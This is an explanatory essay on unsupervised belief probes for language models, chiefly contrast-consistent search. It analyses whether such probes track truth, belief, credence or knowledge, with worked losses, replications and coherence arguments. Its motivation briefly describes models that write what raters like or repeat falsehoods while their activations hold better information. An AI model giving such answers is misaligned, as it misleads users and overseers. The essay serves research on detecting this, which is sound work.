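# What unsupervised belief probes measure: a model's credence or the truth about the world

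## What could a belief probe be measuring?

A belief probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to assign a statement a value between 0 and 1. Researchers interpret a high value as a sign that the statement is true or that the model treats it as true. The literature often conflates these two claims. Researchers are interested in probes because a model can repeat a popular misconception, or write what its raters like to read, even when its activations contain more accurate information than its answer.

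### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then updates every vector using information from other tokens. The vector at a given layer and token is called an *activation*. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains why the choice of token matters. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at "The" in "The earth is round" contains no information about the rest of the sentence, while the activation at "round" can include information from all of it. If the model evaluates whether the sentence is true and stores the result, the end of the sentence, in a fairly late layer, is a sensible place to look for it.

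The simplest *probe* is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds everything up together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a function called the sigmoid:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation for the text $x$, which is the probe's only input, $\theta$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. The sigmoid turns a total of 0 into 0.5 and a total of about 1.39 into 0.8. The output looks like a probability because a sigmoid always produces a number between 0 and 1, but what it is the probability of, if anything, depends on how training sets the weights.

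Supervised training uses labels. Azaria and Mitchell, whose method Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed, assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects. They labeled true statements 1, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and false statements 0, such as "Rome is the name of a country". Training adjusts the probe until its outputs are close to these labels.

Unsupervised training works without labels, so it has to find its signal in the structure of the data. The founding paper is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses *contrast pairs*, two texts that differ only in giving opposite answers to the same question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to give the two texts confident and opposite values without telling it which answer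 is right.

### Why do without labels

Burns and colleagues start from how ordinary training can lead a model away from the truth. A model that imitates human text may learn human errors, and a model that writes for human approval may learn errors that its raters fail to catch. A supervised probe has the same weakness. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, it most directly learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only where the labeller got it right. Because people cannot label questions they cannot answer, experimenters use only statements that hardly anyone disputes and hope that the probe still works on questions such as how a $15 minimum wage affects unemployment.

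The same motive still drives research outside probing. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe an algorithm that elicits skills from a pretrained model without human labels. It is competitive with training on human labels at spotting common misconceptions, checking mathematical answers and judging helpfulness.

Another reason to avoid labels is that researchers have no ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what the researchers themselves think they know, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Anyone can label an easy statement as true or false, but that label may still be the wrong one for training a probe to read the model's opinion, because the model may be mistaken. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists using ground-truth labels as stand-ins for model knowledge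 among the flawed assumptions of existing probes, arguing that a probe trained this way ends up reflecting the labeller's choices.

### Four candidate targets

Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.8 in the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (the capital is Canberra). What should a perfect probe output?

If the target is *world truth*, meaning whether the statement is true regardless of what any model or person thinks, the output should be 0. This target is demanding because the probe has access only to the model's activations, which would have to encode the right answer even though the model believes the wrong one.

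If the target is *categorical belief*, meaning the model takes a statement to be true or false, with no degree attached, the output should be 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes three such attitudes: believing a statement, disbelieving it, and suspending judgement. A two-way classifier cannot represent suspended judgement, and *The Trilemma of Truth* also objects to existing probes on this ground. They label statements "true" or "false" even when the statements are about things absent from the model's training data or are too vague to settle.

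*Credence* is the model's degree of belief in a statement, between 0 and 1. If the model's credence in a statement is 0.8, a perfect credence probe would output 0.8. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* uses "degree of confidence" for the same thing. The Lockean thesis, a common way of connecting credence to categorical belief, is that believing a statement means having a credence in it above some threshold (Rebus Community, *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*). With a threshold of 0.7, the model believes statements in which its credence is above 0.7, disbelieves those in which it is below 0.3, and suspends judgement on those in between.

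Some researchers doubt that text predictors have beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the standard arguments for that view and treat the question as largely empirical. Recent behavioural evidence gives some support to the idea that models have credences in particular. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden belief from many of a model's responses about a case, then tests how much of that belief's predictive power is captured by a single probability the model outputs. For the best models, that probability captures over 90% of it. For weak models it captures much less, and the inferred belief fits their actions less coherently. Capable models therefore seem to have something fairly stable that "credence" could refer to, but evidence from outputs can't show where in the activations it is, or whether it is in one place at all.

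*Knowledge*, in the strict sense, is belief that is true, but not by luck. A false statement cannot be known, so a probe that measures knowledge should output 0 for Sydney. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case that the luck condition excludes. John sees what he takes to be a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is hidden from his view. John has a reason for his belief, but the belief is true only by luck.

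Fierro and colleagues review five philosophical definitions of knowledge, which disagree about what, if anything, it requires beyond true belief. They find that language-model researchers have used the word "somewhat haphazardly". Much of that work credits a model with knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, even though the same model may put Berlin in one sentence about the capital of Germany and Hamburg in a paraphrase of it. Farquhar and colleagues say openly that they use "knowledge" more loosely, as shorthand for real-world information encoded in a model's weights.

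The targets differ further on two more statements, both true. Suppose the model assigns a credence of 0.55 to "Thallium has the atomic number 81" and only 0.1 to "Reno lies further west than Los Angeles", which many people also reject because they picture California on the coast and Nevada inland. With the threshold at 0.7, perfect probes would output the following.

| Statement | World truth | Categorical belief | Credence | Knowledge |
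| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia (false) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Thallium has the atomic number 81 (true) | 1 | neither: the model suspends judgement | 0.55 | 0 |
| Reno lies further west than Los Angeles (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

No two columns agree. The thallium row depends on the threshold for belief. With a threshold of 0.5, the model counts as believing the statement, and whether it also knows the statement depends on why it considers the statement more likely true than false.

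A perfect knowledge probe can also give 0 to both a statement and its negation. The model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it doesn't know this, because it is false. It doesn't know that Sydney is not the capital either, because it doesn't believe it. World truth always flips between a statement and its negation, and so do credences that obey the laws of probability (0.8 becomes 0.2). A training rule that requires opposite values for every contrast pair therefore cannot identify knowledge in the strict sense, except on questions where the model knows the answer.

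### What accuracy can and cannot tell apart

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy, which is how often its output, rounded to 0 or 1, matches the true label. On the three statements, a perfect probe for world truth scores three out of three, while a perfect credence probe scores one out of three because its output reflects the model's mistakes about Sydney and Reno. Tuning the credence probe until it scored three out of three would make it a worse measure of the model's credences.

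Two of the examples that Burns and colleagues use are "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?". If a model gives "yes" a credence of 0.99 for the first and 0.01 for the second, its credences round to 1 and 0, which are also the values for world truth and categorical belief. Knowledge is also 1 and 0, because the model presumably knows that cats are mammals and cannot know something false. When the model is right and confident, accuracy against true labels therefore cannot show which of these four targets a probe measures, however many such questions the test contains.

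Other properties besides the four targets could pass a test like this. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that coincide, or nearly coincide, with truth on clean data, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by most Westerners". A probe that tracked any of these would also score well. Two later papers acknowledge the general problem as a limitation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) states that truthfulness probes may not measure truth as an idealised concept, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) states that its probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. Neither paper settles which property the probes follow.

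### The goal in the founding paper

Burns and colleagues describe the probe's target in different ways. In their formal problem statement, the goal is to answer each question correctly, which makes the target truth about the world. Their introduction describes a search for a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge", with both words in quotation marks. For misleading prompts, the goal is to discover latent knowledge even when the model outputs false text. The probe outputs a "probability" that a statement is true, and they name calibrating these probabilities as future work. Farquhar and colleagues take the underlying hypothesis to be that if a model represents knowledge, it probably does so as credences that follow the laws of probability.

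The measurements fit the problem statement best. Across ten datasets, and averaged over the five models that had not trained on them, CCS matched the labels 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. A supervised probe reached 83.7%. These figures clearly measure how well CCS answers questions, but they are ambiguous about belief, because when CCS disagrees with a label, it could have misread the model or correctly read a model that was wrong.

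The test with misleading prompts comes closer to measuring belief. Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They caution that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may be due more to the strangeness of the prompt than to imitation of falsehoods. Even if imitation caused the drop, the experiment separates only what a model outputs from what its activations carry. It was not designed to separate belief from truth, because the prefix is meant to corrupt the model's answer without changing its opinion, and the test scores that opinion by its agreement with the correct label.

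The two goals coincide under two conditions that Burns and colleagues list among their limitations. The model must be able to evaluate whether the input is true, and it must actually be doing so. Its verdict is then the right answer, so reading its belief is a way of reading the truth. This is a fair assumption for much of their test material, which asks whether a film review is positive or what topic an article covers, so shifting between the goals does little harm there. They add that it is not clear exactly when the conditions hold.

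Uncertainty about what a probe measures matters a great deal on hard questions. People need unsupervised probes for questions they cannot answer themselves, where nobody can check whether the model is right. Suppose a probe returns 0.9 for the claim that a new compound is toxic. If the probe measures truth about the world, the compound is probably toxic. If it measures categorical belief, the model believes the compound is toxic but may be wrong. If it measures credence, the model assigns a 10% chance to the compound being harmless, and a chemist would still want to know how often the model is right at that level of confidence. If it measures knowledge, the claim is true and the model's belief is more than a lucky guess. Which of these a user should want depends on the purpose, but the probe's output is 0.9 in every case, and a high score on film reviews does not show the chemist which reading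 is correct.

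## Does contrast-consistent search look for truth, firm belief or credence?

A probe's training objective determines which outputs count as good, so it can help show what the probe measures. The CCS objective doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, and it favours outputs near 0 and 1 even when the model's credence lies in between.

### How the method works

Burns and colleagues start from contrast pairs, which are two versions of a text that end in mutually exclusive answers. The answers can be "yes" and "no" or, for a film review, "positive" and "negative". The researchers record the model's activation at the last token of each version. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

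The two texts differ in two obvious ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A probe that merely detected the word "Yes" would give every pair opposite values and tell us nothing. To hide the word, Burns and colleagues normalise each class separately. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that both groups are centred on zero. (They also rescale the activations, which they consider less important.)

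Contrast-consistent search then fits a linear probe to the normalised activations by repeatedly adjusting the probe's weights slightly to lower a penalty called the loss. It repeats this from ten random starting points and keeps the run with the lowest loss, without using any labels.

The trained probe gives an output $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Both $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ estimate the probability that the answer is yes, and CCS averages them:

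$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1-p^-)\right]$$

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 average to 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is yes.

The contrast-consistent search loss doesn't determine whether high values mean "true" or "false". If a probe gives every pair values that add up to 1, swapping its high and low outputs leaves the loss unchanged. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues try both assignments on each test set and keep the one that agrees better with the true labels. The evaluation therefore uses labels, but only to make a single binary choice, and the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. The choice also assumes that the model is right more often than wrong. If the model were mistaken about most of the test questions, this step would invert a perfect belief probe, labelling what the model believes as false.

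Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell which side is true without labels, which they say is possible in principle. If two statements fall on opposite sides, exactly one of them should be true, so "both are true" should fall on the false side and "at least one is true" on the true side. This works only if the model can evaluate "and" and "or". It suits a belief probe better than labels do because it relies on the model's logic rather than on the model being right about the world.

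### The two terms of the loss

For each pair, the loss is the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency term is 0 when the probe's outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It stops the probe from rating both as true or both as false. But a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text also satisfies it. The confidence term prevents this by adding a penalty equal to the square of the smaller output, which is 0.25 for that probe. A probe that outputs 0 for everything would minimise the confidence term, but it gets a penalty of 1 from the consistency term.

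Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. That law holds for truth, but it does not require degrees of belief to be close to 0 or 1. Someone can give a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads and be certain that it will either land heads or not, without breaking any law of probability. So the confidence term requires values close to 0 or 1, which truth and firm opinions have but credences generally lack.

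### What the loss rewards

When a pair of outputs is consistent, $(p, 1-p)$, the consistency term is zero and the loss is the square of the smaller output. The loss is 0.16 at (0.6, 0.4), 0.04 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.0001 at (0.99, 0.01). The calculation does not use the model's credence. If that credence is 0.6, a probe that outputs exactly 0.6 has 1,600 times the loss of a probe that outputs 0.99.

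Levinstein and Herrmann use this kind of example to argue that training will drive the outputs to the extremes whatever the model's subjective probabilities are. They conclude that CCS probes can at best recover the model's categorical beliefs. They add that the loss is not a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when forecasters report the probability they actually hold.

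The three statements about Sydney, thallium and Reno show how the loss treats each candidate target. Suppose a probe gave exactly the right output for a target, both for the statement and for its negation. Its CCS loss would be:

| Statement (and the model's credence in it) | World truth | Categorical belief | Credence | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia (0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
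| Thallium has the atomic number 81 (0.55) | 0 | no value: the model suspends judgement | 0.20 | 1 |
| Reno lies further west than Los Angeles (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The perfect credence probe has a higher loss than the perfect truth probe on every row. World truth and categorical belief both have a loss of 0 for Sydney and Reno, even though they give opposite answers, so the loss doesn't distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same tie holds for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. The thallium row suggests that even "categorical belief" overstates what the search finds, since the loss is lower for a firm answer even where the model has no firm opinion.

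The original confidence term has a separate flaw, which is that it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The pair (0.6, 0.2) is incoherent because it adds up to 0.8. Its consistency and confidence terms are 0.04 each, so its loss is 0.08, half that of the coherent pair (0.6, 0.4). The pair (0.8, 0.4) is just as far from adding up to 1, yet its loss is 0.20. The loss therefore favours lower outputs. If a probe had to give every text the same output, its loss would be lowest at 0.4.

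Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the smallest of four numbers: the two outputs and 1 minus each of them. The loss for (0.8, 0.4) then falls to 0.08 as well, and a constant probe does equally well at 0.4 and 0.6. This removes the bias toward low outputs, but an incoherent pair can still have a lower loss than a coherent one. The loss is still 0.08 for (0.6, 0.2) and 0.16 for (0.6, 0.4), although only the second pair sums to 1.

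A linear probe applies the same weights to every text, so it cannot set each output separately, but its outputs still need not match the model's credences. Suppose the totals before the sigmoid are 0.405 and −0.405, which give outputs of 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the weights by ten gives 0.983 and 0.017, and the loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0003 without changing any answers. Pairs whose two totals have the same sign limit this scaling. As the weights grow, both of their outputs approach 0 or both approach 1, and the loss for such a pair rises to 1 or more. How extreme the outputs become therefore depends on how cleanly the probe splits the pairs in the training set, which is different from how confident the model is about a particular question.

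In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Fry, Fallows and colleagues trained CCS probes on two parts of one version of UnifiedQA, the encoder (which reads the input) and the decoder (which produces the answer), using yes-no questions about short passages. The encoder probe gave much more confident outputs, but its accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe, whose outputs clustered around 0.5. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop reading CCS outputs as probabilities. The result covers only one model and one dataset, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

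The probe's outputs might still rank statements by the model's credences, even though the numbers don't match those credences. The most extreme outputs would then go to the statements the model is surest of. The loss neither guarantees this nor rules it out, and testing it would require an independent measure of the model's credences.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) on ten datasets covering reviews, topics, inferences between sentences, story endings, questions about passages and common sense. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60% for training and 40% for testing, and tried about nine prompt wordings per dataset. Their averages exclude T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. All six models date from 2019 to 2021, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

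| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot (the model's own answers) | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Supervised probe (the ceiling) | 83.7% | 2.4 |

"Calibrated" here means only that Burns and colleagues shifted the threshold until the model gave each answer half the time. The results also vary widely around the means. CCS beat the calibrated answers by 12.7 points on T5 but did 2.2 points worse than them on RoBERTa.

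All four rows measure agreement with the true labels, so none of them shows whether CCS found the model's beliefs. If a model held correct beliefs on 75% of these questions, a perfect belief probe would score 75%, well below the ceiling. The supervised probe shows that the activations contain information about the right answers that CCS misses, but not that the model believes those answers.

Two other results in the paper count against some simpler explanations. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, so it had not just learned which answer word tends to be right in one dataset. In another test, Burns and colleagues arranged the input so that DeBERTa's outputs carried little information about the answer. CCS still reached 93.7%, compared with 71.6% for a method that used those outputs. This is good evidence that CCS does more than reproduce the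 model's output. But a feature that works across tasks and differs from the output could still be truth, the model's opinion, or what most people would think.

There is also reason to doubt that the loss contributes much to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues tried a method that uses neither term of the loss. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and classifies by the direction along which these differences vary most. It scored 70.1%, about a point below CCS. Fry and colleagues likewise attribute the success of CCS to the contrast pairs rather than the particular loss. In their tests, on five datasets and three models, even probes with random weights averaged 63.9%, against 71.1% for CCS, so 50% is too low a baseline for judging these accuracies.

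### A replication on plain factual sentences

The examples in the 2022 paper are simple factual questions, but much of its data consists of longer texts such as reviews. Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on data closer to those examples. They paired short statements about science and companies with their negations and trained probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, which is effectively chance because 50% is the lowest possible score.

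| Layer of LLaMA 30b | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

In the last and fourth-from-last layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. They gave almost every sentence without a negation a value near 1, although only about half of these sentences were true. In the eighth-from-last layer, the probe reached a low loss in some other way but was no more accurate. It would be strange to say that LLaMA believes nearly every sentence that lacks a "not", so these probes cannot be measuring categorical belief either.

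Normalisation should have prevented this, but it only makes the averages of the two classes equal and leaves other differences in place. For example, a feature might be 1 for plain sentences and −1 for negated ones, except that 5% of the values are flipped. The average for plain sentences is then 0.9, so after subtraction most of them have the value 0.1, while most negated sentences have −0.1. The sign still identifies the class of most sentences, and large weights can turn these small values into outputs near 1 and 0. Levinstein and Herrmann expect a more sophisticated normalisation to work better, but they doubt it would rescue the basic approach.

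The probes in the table were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which can exploit leftover differences more easily than a linear probe can, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results from the other setups they tried. CCS also does not fail on every model of this family. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained linear CCS probes on Llama-2-7b and got 99% to 100% on three sets of simple factual statements, but 54% on a set of inferences between sentences. Whether CCS finds anything that tracks the right answers depends heavily on the data, and researchers can't tell from the loss alone whether it has.

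### Would a different confidence term help?

Burns and colleagues left the calibration of the probabilities to future work. Without the confidence term, which pushes outputs to the extremes, the loss would no longer penalize a probe that accurately reports a credence of 0.6, but it wouldn't favor that probe over other consistent ones either. Every consistent pair would have a loss of 0, whether it was (0.6, 0.4), (0.99, 0.01) or (0.5, 0.5).

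Schouten and Bloem removed the confidence term from CCS on the five datasets where CCS had worked well, and accuracy fell from 87–100% to 60–70%. When they removed only the consistency term instead, accuracy stayed at 81–100%. This counts against the view that CCS works by enforcing a law of probability, because the consistency term, which expresses that law, mattered less to accuracy.

The confidence term evidently does more than prevent outputs of 0.5 everywhere. Schouten and Bloem blocked the trivial solutions in other ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions in which the data do not vary, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 77%. They explain that many directions in the activations barely vary from text to text. Along such a direction every total is close to 0 and every output is close to 0.5, so the two outputs in a pair add up to about 1 but carry little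 information. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions that vary a lot, which in contrast pairs often include the feature that separates the two texts.

They therefore replace both terms with a single criterion. Adding the two activations in a pair cancels out any feature that takes opposite values in the two texts, so their method finds the direction in which these sums vary least relative to the activations themselves. This is an eigenproblem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly, with no random starting points. The method's accuracy matches that of CCS almost exactly where CCS is reliable, and lies between CCS's worst and best runs elsewhere. But the method returns a direction with no probability attached, so it isn't designed to recover credences. It also doesn't guarantee that the direction tracks truth. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the top direction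 appeared to track whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, while the second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

Fry and colleagues propose another replacement, which rewards a large distance between the two activations in a pair and a midpoint close to zero. Its average accuracy is 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. However, they used true labels to set the balance between the two goals, so part of the gain may come from supervision. The gain is again measured as agreement with the truth.

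The remaining option is to replace the confidence term with a strictly proper scoring rule, which would stop rewarding exaggeration. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that such a rule has to compare each output with the statement's actual truth-value. Training would then need labels, and the probe would learn to predict the truth from the model's activations, whether or not its outputs matched the model's credences.

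## Can the laws of probability single out the model's credences?

Many features besides a model's credences satisfy the laws of probability, and checking more laws doesn't solve this. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) checks one law, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A stricter test would check every law over many related statements. If a model has orderly credences, they will pass, but a feature that passes isn't necessarily the model's opinion. Some researchers treat even the single check as enough to identify that opinion. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which builds on CCS, interprets the standard probe's output as "the model's internal estimate of the truth".

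### What the axioms require

Take a finite list of statements. A *possible world* is any logically consistent way of making each of them true or false. A probability function $P$ has to satisfy three axioms:

$$P(A) \ge 0$$

$$P(A) = 1 \ \text{ if } A \text{ is true in every world}$$

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) \ \text{ if } A \text{ and } B \text{ cannot both be true}$$

The law that CCS checks follows from these, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true and one of them always is.

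Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a set of credences *coherent* if some probability function gives exactly those values. A classic result of Bruno de Finetti's describes the coherent sets geometrically. Write each possible world $w$ as a list $v_w$, with a 1 for every statement that is true in it and a 0 for every statement that is false. The credences $q$ are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of these lists:

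$$q = \sum_w \pi_w v_w, \qquad \pi_w \ge 0, \qquad \sum_w \pi_w = 1$$

This holds because a probability function assigns each statement the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, which is the weighted average of its 1s and 0s. Conversely, any non-negative weights on the worlds that add up to 1 define a probability function.

Hess and Levine illustrate this with three statements about the weather: it will be warm, it will rain, and it will be both warm and rainy. Only four worlds are possible: (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). These points are the corners of a tetrahedron within a cube, and the coherent credences are the points inside the tetrahedron or on its surface. The tetrahedron fills one sixth of the cube, so the laws exclude most combinations. For example, credences of 0.6 for warm, 0.7 for rain and 0.2 for both are excluded because the probability of warm or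 rain would be 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.1. Checking only that the credences in each statement and its negation add up to 1 would miss this, since all three statements could pass.

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will be warm, 0.7 that it will rain and 0.2 that it will do both. They should think it fair to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it is warm for 0.6, buy one that pays 1 if it rains for 0.7, and sell one that pays 1 if it does both for 0.2. Together the trades cost them 1.1 and pay back at most 1, so they lose money whatever the weather. The Dutch book theorem states that credences permit a sure loss like this if and only if they are incoherent. That is a reason to expect a sensible agent to have coherent credences. But a search for credences has to infer that a feature is what the agent believes because the feature is coherent, and the theorem doesn't support that inference.

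### Four features that pass

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Brazil and offers three answers: São Paulo (A), Brasília (B) and Rio de Janeiro (C). Only B is right. The model gives São Paulo the highest credence, but predicts that most people would answer Rio. The table lists some features that a probe might find in its activations. The last row describes a different model, whose credences are incoherent.

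| Feature | A | B | C | Sum | Coherent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| The model's credence | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | yes |
| The model's forecast of what a person would answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | yes |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | yes |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no |
| Credences of an incoherent model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | no |

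Requiring probabilities to sum to 1 across three answers rules out a feature that always outputs 0.5, because its outputs sum to 1.5. That feature satisfies the same requirement when there are only two answers, so CCS needs its confidence term to exclude it. But a uniform feature, which assigns 1/3 to each of the three answers, is just as uninformative and still passes the three-answer test.

World truth, the model's credence and the forecast of other people's answers also pass, though each gives a different city the highest probability. No coherence test could separate them, because coherence tests only check whether something is a probability function, and all three are. Blends pass too. For example, averaging the model's credence and its forecast gives (0.4, 0.15, 0.45).

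Adding statements doesn't help either. With $N$ possible worlds, a coherent assignment has $N-1$ free numbers, because the $N$ weights must add up to 1. Three exclusive answers leave two free numbers. Ten unrelated yes-or-no statements, together with all their combinations, must satisfy more constraints, but they have 1,024 possible worlds and so leave 1,023 free numbers. The laws fix every value only if just one world is possible, in which case logic alone determines the answers.

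The test can also reject the right feature. If a model's credences are incoherent, such as (0.7, 0.3, 0.2), a probe that measures them perfectly will fail, while a probe for the model's forecast of what people would say can pass. Real models may well be incoherent to some degree.

A good predictor should arguably avoid incoherent credences. Hess and Levine restate a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. With a squared penalty, the coherent replacement for (0.7, 0.3, 0.2) is about (0.63, 0.23, 0.13), and its penalty is about 0.013 lower whichever answer is right. But a language model's basic training scores its predictions of the next token, not its internal credences about Brazil, so the theorem gives only weak grounds for expecting coherent credences inside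 the model.

### What a demand for confidence selects

Hess and Levine suggest training probes on two quantities, a measure of incoherence and a measure of indecisiveness. One of their options for indecisiveness is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_w \pi_w \ln \pi_w$$

Entropy is 0 when a single world has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal. In the Brazil example, it is 1.10 for the uniform feature, 0.80 for the model's credence, 0.64 for its forecast of people's answers and 0 for world truth. A search for low entropy would therefore rank the forecast above the model's credence, because the model's probabilities are more concentrated for what people would say than for which city is the capital.

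The coherent assignments with an entropy of 0 are the corners of the coherent set, and each corner is a possible world. World truth is one of them, but (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are corners too, and the criterion does not favour Brasília over São Paulo or Rio. Over a large set of related statements, a corner is a complete and consistent account of how things could be, so a sufficiently thorough conspiracy theory could be one.

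Leaving out the confidence term doesn't always remove the pressure towards extreme values. Hess and Levine consider a probe whose input to the sigmoid contains random noise with standard deviation $S$. With a logarithmic measure of incoherence, the expected penalty for a statement with credence $p$ is about $S^2p(1-p)/2$, which is $0.125S^2$ at a credence of 0.5 but only $0.045S^2$ at 0.9. They offer this as a possible substitute for a confidence term, but it biases measurements of credence away from uncertain values.

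### True and commonly believed

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that coherence cannot isolate truth. One of their examples is the property "true and commonly believed". For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, the laws of probability guarantee that

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P(x)) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{, or not } P(x)) = 1$$

because the two expressions in brackets are negations of each other. They conclude that a coherence test cannot tell an encoding of truth from an encoding of this mixed property.

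The equation is correct, but it doesn't describe what a CCS probe does with a contrast pair. The probe applies the same weights to both texts. If it detects "true and commonly believed", then on the negated text its output should depend on whether the *negation* is true and commonly believed. The equation instead asks whether the original sentence is false or not commonly believed. If we apply the property uniformly, the sum is

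$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P(x)) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ and } P(\text{not } x))$$

This is the probability that whichever sentence is true is also commonly believed, and it equals 1 only if common opinion is certain to be right. Suppose most people reject "Reno lies further west than Los Angeles". The sentence is true but not commonly believed, and its negation is commonly believed but false, so both get 0 and the consistency term is 1. The property "true or asserted in textbooks" can fail in the opposite direction, because when textbooks assert a falsehood, both the falsehood and its negation get 1.

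In practice this may not be enough to exclude the mixed property. On pairs where common opinion is right, "true and commonly believed" matches truth and has a loss of 0. If common opinion is wrong on 5% of the pairs, the mixed property's average loss is 0.05, and a noisy probe for truth could easily have a higher loss.

Another of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples, "believed by most people", works better. If everyone has an opinion on every question, then apart from ties a majority believes either a sentence or its negation but not both, so the values add up to 1. The richer laws can rule out majority opinion, though, because it can be incoherent across related statements. Suppose one person expects warmth and rain, a second only warmth, and a third only rain. Majorities expect warmth and expect rain, but only one person expects both, so the majority's verdicts on warmth, rain and both together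 are (1, 1, 0), which matches no possible world. The *share* of people who believe each statement is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which is coherent because it is an average of three possible worlds. The opinions of any single consistent person are coherent too. So Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion stands, although their first example illustrates it poorly.

### Two theorems about arbitrary features

Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by following any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as giving 1 to questions with an even number of letters. The probe outputs $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h$ for the "No" text, so its answer to each question is $h$. The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency term is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0.

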